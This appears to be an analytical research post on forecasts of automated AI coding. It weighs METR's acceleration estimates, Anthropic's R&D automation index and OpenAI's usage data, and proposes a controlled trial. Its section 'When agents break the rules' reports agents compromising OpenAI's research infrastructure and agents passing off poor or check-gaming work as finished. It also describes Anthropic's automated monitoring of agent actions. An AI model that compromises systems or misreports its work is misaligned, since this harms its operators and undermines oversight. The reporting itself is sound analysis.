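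Greenblatt published a table of probabilities in spring 2026. An unofficial summary, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives his chances of an automated coder as 11% by the end of 2026, 27% by the end of 2027 and 39% by the end of 2028. These numbers need some caution because the summary conflicts with his own post on a later milestone. They are consistent, though, with his 30% chance of parity, a harder milestone, by the end of 2028, and with a comment under the AI Futures Project's April update, apparently by Greenblatt, that puts his automated coder forecast slightly earlier than Lifland's. He warns that his numbers are unstable and says that he moved his forecast noticeably later after another week of thought.

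METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. It assumes that AI had automated between a quarter and half of the work by January 2026, and that software efficiency was then improving fivefold each year. The date depends mostly on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much capability it takes to automate more of the work. Automating 99% of AI research is a broader milestone than the automated coder, so 2032 is compatible with an automated coder several years earlier. The model is deliberately conservative and has no superexponential growth, but it also gives a date in the early 2030s, which suggests that the superexponential assumption is not the only reason to expect automation within a decade.

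### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after these forecasts, METR published a new kind of measurement. After investigating inside Anthropic for several months, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making the whole company's progress about 1.7x as fast, which implies a much larger gain in engineers' productivity. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The agreement between the three methods gave no sign that this might happen, presumably because they all relied on the same model of how AI speeds up research.

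The November update reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. That milestone includes the automated coder, so they should expect the automated coder by the end of 2027. This puts Lifland's median at least two years earlier than it was in August.

The group used several methods to reach the new forecast. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the simulations to match a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 moved the median later, because this implied slower growth between the two dates. A straight extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. The latest of these dates came from extrapolating employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

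The first of these methods needs particular caution because it discards all but the few simulations in which AI had already sped up progress by an amount that was very unlikely under the model. Those simulations may be right, but if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, picking out its most extreme results may not correct the mistake. The forecasters couldn't reach firm conclusions about why the model had failed, and they published quickly because they considered the subject urgent.

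Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised by METR's findings because the companies had been reporting such speedups for months. He argues that forecasters should have believed them earlier. But in a later post, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

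How far the forecast dates should move depends mainly on whether METR's estimate is right. Outsiders can't check all of it, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. If the true pace was 1.3x, at the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speedup from AI alone would be only about 1.2x. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so that result would give little reason to abandon the August forecasts.

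## Whether the threshold has already been reached

Jacob Pfau proposed removing individual contributors in a spring 2026 post, where he also asked forecasters how likely it was that AI had already met the automated coder bar. Their published forecasts implied that it probably hadn't. Kokotajlo's median date in the AI Futures Project's April update was mid-2028, and Greenblatt gave an 11% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2026. But forecasters infer such dates from uplift and time horizons, and nobody has measured how fast an AI company would progress without its engineers. The bar is also lower than the name "automated coder" suggests.

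### The case for yes

The human-only company is easier to beat than a real AI company, because it has today's engineers but none of today's coding tools. According to Anthropic, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and many of its staff thought this code was about as good as their own.

Running many copies of the AI can also make up for mediocre skill, at least on tasks it can do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic doesn't publish what share of its compute these agents use, but 5% would be enough to run a great many. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the heaviest tenth of users in its research organisation each use more than $7,000 of tokens a day at customer prices. Five per cent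 of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is about $2.5 billion, which would let almost 1,000 people use tokens at that rate every day of the year.

The AI-only company keeps its researchers, who can decide which experiments are worth running, so the AI only has to carry them out. Claude is extremely good at that when success is easy to measure. Anthropic tests each new model by having it try to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

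The uplift figures can also support the view that the threshold has been reached. If AI were equally good at every coding task, a serial uplift of 2x, or 4x in parallel terms, would mean that AI added three units of labour to the engineers' one, and so could do three times their work alone. On this assumption, AI would pass the test at a serial uplift of about 1.4x (2x in parallel terms), which is Greenblatt's estimate for research engineering at the start of 2026.

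The argument fails if AI is very good at some tasks and useless at others. The table uses the AI Futures model's formulas to show both extremes.

| Serial uplift | Parallel uplift | AI-only output if AI is equally good at every task (engineers = 1) | Share of tasks AI does if it does some for free and cannot do the rest | AI-only output in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2x | 1 | 37% | 0 |
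| 2x | 4x | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| 4x | 16x | 15 | 84% | 0 |

Any of these uplifts could therefore come from an AI that passes or from one that would leave the company at a standstill.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

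Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. These problems cast doubt on the 26% figure, but they are less likely to explain the steep rise since February if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

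The absence of any work at AL5 is weaker evidence than it seems that AI hasn't reached the automated coder threshold. At AL5, an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution. With an automated coder, researchers can still choose the problem and judge the result, so AL4 might be enough if the supervision took little time and didn't require an engineer.

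The share of the engineers' work that Claude could do alone may be higher or lower than 26%. The index covers research as well as coding, so if coding were half the total and Claude led nothing else, it would be leading 52% of the coding. The ratings also describe how people work with Claude now. An engineer who is at her desk anyway may closely direct a task that Claude could have done from a single prompt. But the supervision at AL4 may include interventions without which the task would have failed.

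In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It is a good indication of that, but the share of work AI leads, like the share of code it writes, is an average over tasks, and the AI-only company's speed depends mostly on the tasks AI does worst. Suppose Claude led 99% of the coding at one company and 26% at another. The first company would fail the test if the remaining 1% were diagnosing stalled training runs and Claude could not do it. The second would pass if Claude could already do the other 74% and the engineers had just been slow to hand it over.

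### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that needs human direction still falls short of replacing an engineering staff, but OpenAI also published usage data that are more relevant to the test.

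By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. Until June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. Because the ratio measures running time, a slow agent adds more to it than a fast one doing the same task. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly interprets it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

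The data on technical support give more reason to think AI could handle engineering alone. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels. Attendance has fallen at several teams' sessions for fixing researchers' experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI staff also report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the research infrastructure, where problems are among the most likely to halt a company without engineers. But the people asking the agents for help are still technical staff, who can tell whether the answer worked.

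OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded. Success rates rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Whether an AI-only company could manage with this much help depends on how long the interventions take. In the hypothetical company of 100 staff, an AI system could pass only if it needed no more than about one hour of help for every 19 hours of engineering. If half of all six-hour tasks needed 15 minutes of help, the system would need one hour for every 48 hours of engineering, well within the limit. If they needed an hour each, it would need one hour for every 12 and would not pass. OpenAI didn't publish the length of the interventions. Its figure also excludes tasks that failed despite help and the time people spent writing prompts and checking results.

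Naam interprets OpenAI's data pessimistically. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion*, he argued in September that AI could still automate only short chunks of the research process and that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. In his later post, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark the answers, while real work is much messier.

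If Naam is right about the short chunks, this is stronger evidence against an automated coder than anything in Anthropic's index. Somebody has to divide a three-month project into pieces that an agent can finish, keep the pieces consistent, and notice when the plan is wrong. In the AI-only company, researchers would have to do this engineering work in time they need for research. However, the data cover only tasks that staff chose to give to agents. As agents improve, people probably give them vaguer and harder work, which could hold down the measured task length even as ability rises. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail.

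### Projects that AI did without engineers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) came closer to testing AI alone. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

The rejections are strong evidence against the idea that AI can replace researchers, but much weaker evidence against an automated coder, because the AI-only company would have researchers to choose the methods and reject weak results before anyone wrote them up. The agents could do all the engineering, which is, if anything, evidence that the threshold has been reached. But two self-contained academic projects are far easier to engineer than a frontier training run, and they didn't require anyone to maintain a large codebase that many teams share.

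In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), a staff member describes giving AI agents three pieces of his own work in February. The coding task was to rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but he judged it unusable because many of its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing. The models are now several generations old and he spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so the failure is weak evidence about AI in November. His more lasting point is that it's often hard to know what will limit AI until the easier obstacles are gone, so an AI-only company would discover many of its missing skills only after the engineers had left.

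Greenblatt's experience with large software projects, described in the Redwood Research post, suggests that agents benefit greatly from a little human help. He spent one or two hours writing guidance for projects on which agents then did months' worth of work. He also expects large gains if a person gives the agents 15 minutes of tips every day or so, because they often make mistakes that are obvious to someone who barely knows the project. That much help would fit easily within the limit of one hour in nineteen.

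On AI safety research, his agents could complete relatively straightforward tasks that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. The main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement, which he partly made up for by having them work much more thoroughly, including on a lot of low-value work. An AI-only company with spare compute could do the same when each experiment needs few chips, but not when each needs thousands.

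### Anthropic's faster progress

As recently as September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but the estimates were already rising. According to Zvi, the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speedup at 1.5x or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x.

The figure of about 2x comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the 11-week investigation that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. It was higher than the Haiku card's estimate mainly because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from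 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4x if other companies' models are included. METR also warns that the index consists of easily checked tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period it used for comparison.

On the same day, METR said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks Anthropic has also crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Neither threshold tests what AI could do without Anthropic's staff.

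The coding uplift behind such a speedup could still be very large. By Kwa's rough formulas, the 1.7x speedup that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI alone requires researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive. If AI helps only with coding, that requires a coding uplift of about 7x. If this is a serial uplift, the parallel uplift is about 47x, above the 32x that the AI Futures model associates with the threshold. A speedup of only 1.2x, which METR's range also allows, would imply a parallel uplift of about 4x. The evidence is therefore consistent with a company being either well past the model's threshold or far below it. AI probably also speeds up the rest of a researcher's job, in which case the 47x figure is too high.

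METR's interviews are more informative than this arithmetic about what AI does by itself. According to Infobae, staff told METR that AI contributes to research and development mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

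Those contributions may be research ideas, which an automated coder doesn't have to supply. But if Claude could already do Anthropic's engineering with only researchers to direct it, METR would probably have found some teams working that way. Neither METR's published conclusions nor McCandlish's statement mentions any.

The probability that the best models inside AI companies have reached the threshold as of November 2026 seems to be roughly 15%. Before METR's report, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Halstead all gave about a 10% chance of an automated coder by around the end of the year. The report and the weakness of the human-only company are both reasons for a higher estimate. It should not be much higher, mainly because a company without engineers has to finish every essential task, and all the evidence from inside AI companies comes from places where engineers still do the tasks AI finds hardest.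 The probability should be lower for publicly available models.

### When agents break the rules

An AI system that ignores instructions can cause delays that don't show up in the amount of code it writes. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models train. It paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If an AI-only company lost two weeks of all its work each year to such an incident, its annual output would fall by about 4%, enough to make a system that otherwise only just matched the engineers fail the test.

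Smaller failures also slow the work. Greenblatt reports serious productivity losses from agents that stop before finishing a task or treat poor results as good ones. The test should give no credit for work that only appears finished, such as code written to satisfy a faulty check. The time spent finding and redoing that work should count as part of the project.

Monitoring is also part of the AI system's cost. In August, Anthropic's automated monitor examined more than a billion decisions by agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and referred about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Even at two hours per case, reviewing them would occupy only two or three staff. The compute for the monitors should count towards the 5% allowance, because a company couldn't safely run the agents without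 them.

The automated coder test measures the speed of progress, so harm to outsiders counts only if it slows the agent's owner. If an agent broke into another company's computers and its owner lost no time, the break-in wouldn't affect the result. A system could therefore pass the test and still be too dangerous to use.

### A direct test

A company could settle much of this by running Chan and colleagues' three-way trial on real projects, with human-only, AI-only and combined teams. It would choose the projects from its own plans before anyone knew who would do them, and include long projects, maintenance and repairs as well as new experiments. It would then randomly assign each project to one type of team. An even better design would have three separate teams, one of each type, do the same project, so that differences in difficulty between projects wouldn't affect the comparison.

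The company would have to fix the main rules in advance:

- **People.** The AI-only teams would have researchers and managers but nobody doing engineering. Any help they gave the AI beyond normal direction would come out of their research time.
- **Compute.** A project that would normally occupy 1% of the engineers would get 1% of the AI allowance, or 0.05% of the company's compute. All three groups would have the same chips for experiments, with the human-only teams also free to use the chips that the AI would have occupied.
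- **Time.** Engineers would get a few months to get used to working without AI, and the AI-only teams the same time to reorganise. Projects would last up to six months, followed by another six in which each team maintained what it had built.
- **Quality.** Reviewers who didn't know which team had done the work would run hidden tests and repeat the important experiments. Abandoned projects would count as failures instead of dropping out of the results.

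The most important comparison is how quickly the AI-only and human-only teams reach acceptable results. Results from the teams combining humans and AI would show the coding uplift and how much a company would lose by firing its engineers.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose completion times typically vary by a factor of two in either direction. If each group worked on separate projects, a standard calculation shows that each would need about 46 projects for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in speed. If each project took three engineers three months, each of the two groups with engineers would need about 35 engineer-years. At $1 million per engineer-year, the total would be $70 million, which is tiny compared with the billions that Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute. Longer projects would cost more, and a system close to the threshold would need a much larger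 sample.

Even then, the AI-only teams would have an unfair advantage if engineers elsewhere in the company kept the shared infrastructure working. Giving each group its own copy of the codebase and its own part of the computing cluster would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't fully reproduce a company whose engineers had all gone.

### Why companies have little reason to run it

Lost time is a much bigger obstacle than money. A frontier company would have to make some of its best engineers work without AI for months while its rivals used it freely. Many of the engineers might refuse, as METR's open-source developers did. The AI-only teams might waste scarce chips or damage important systems. The company would learn whether engineers alone or AI alone worked faster, but it doesn't intend to use either arrangement because people and AI together are faster than both.

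Publishing the result would also be awkward. A pass could bring demands for regulation and stronger precautions, while a clear failure would undermine a company that was telling investors its AI would soon do its own research. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions from METR's report partly by arguing that details of what is driving the speedup could show others how to go faster. A trial would produce such details. Toner and colleagues observe that evidence on automated AI research already comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and a legal duty to do so could require a trial like this one.

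A pause in the use of AI might provide some of the same information by accident. OpenAI's September post reports that after August 7, when the company added security requirements for its new model, Astra, the chips assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. But the post doesn't compare how much code engineers completed, or how many projects they finished, with and without agents.

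The restrictions mainly affected training and one class of models, so OpenAI's engineers could still use other AI to write code, and the company did not become human-only. The shift of chips to other models suggests that staff would also switch to another coding agent if they lost only their favourite. To learn anything about a human-only company from a future pause, OpenAI would have to withdraw every coding agent long enough for its engineers to get used to working without them, and record what they finished.
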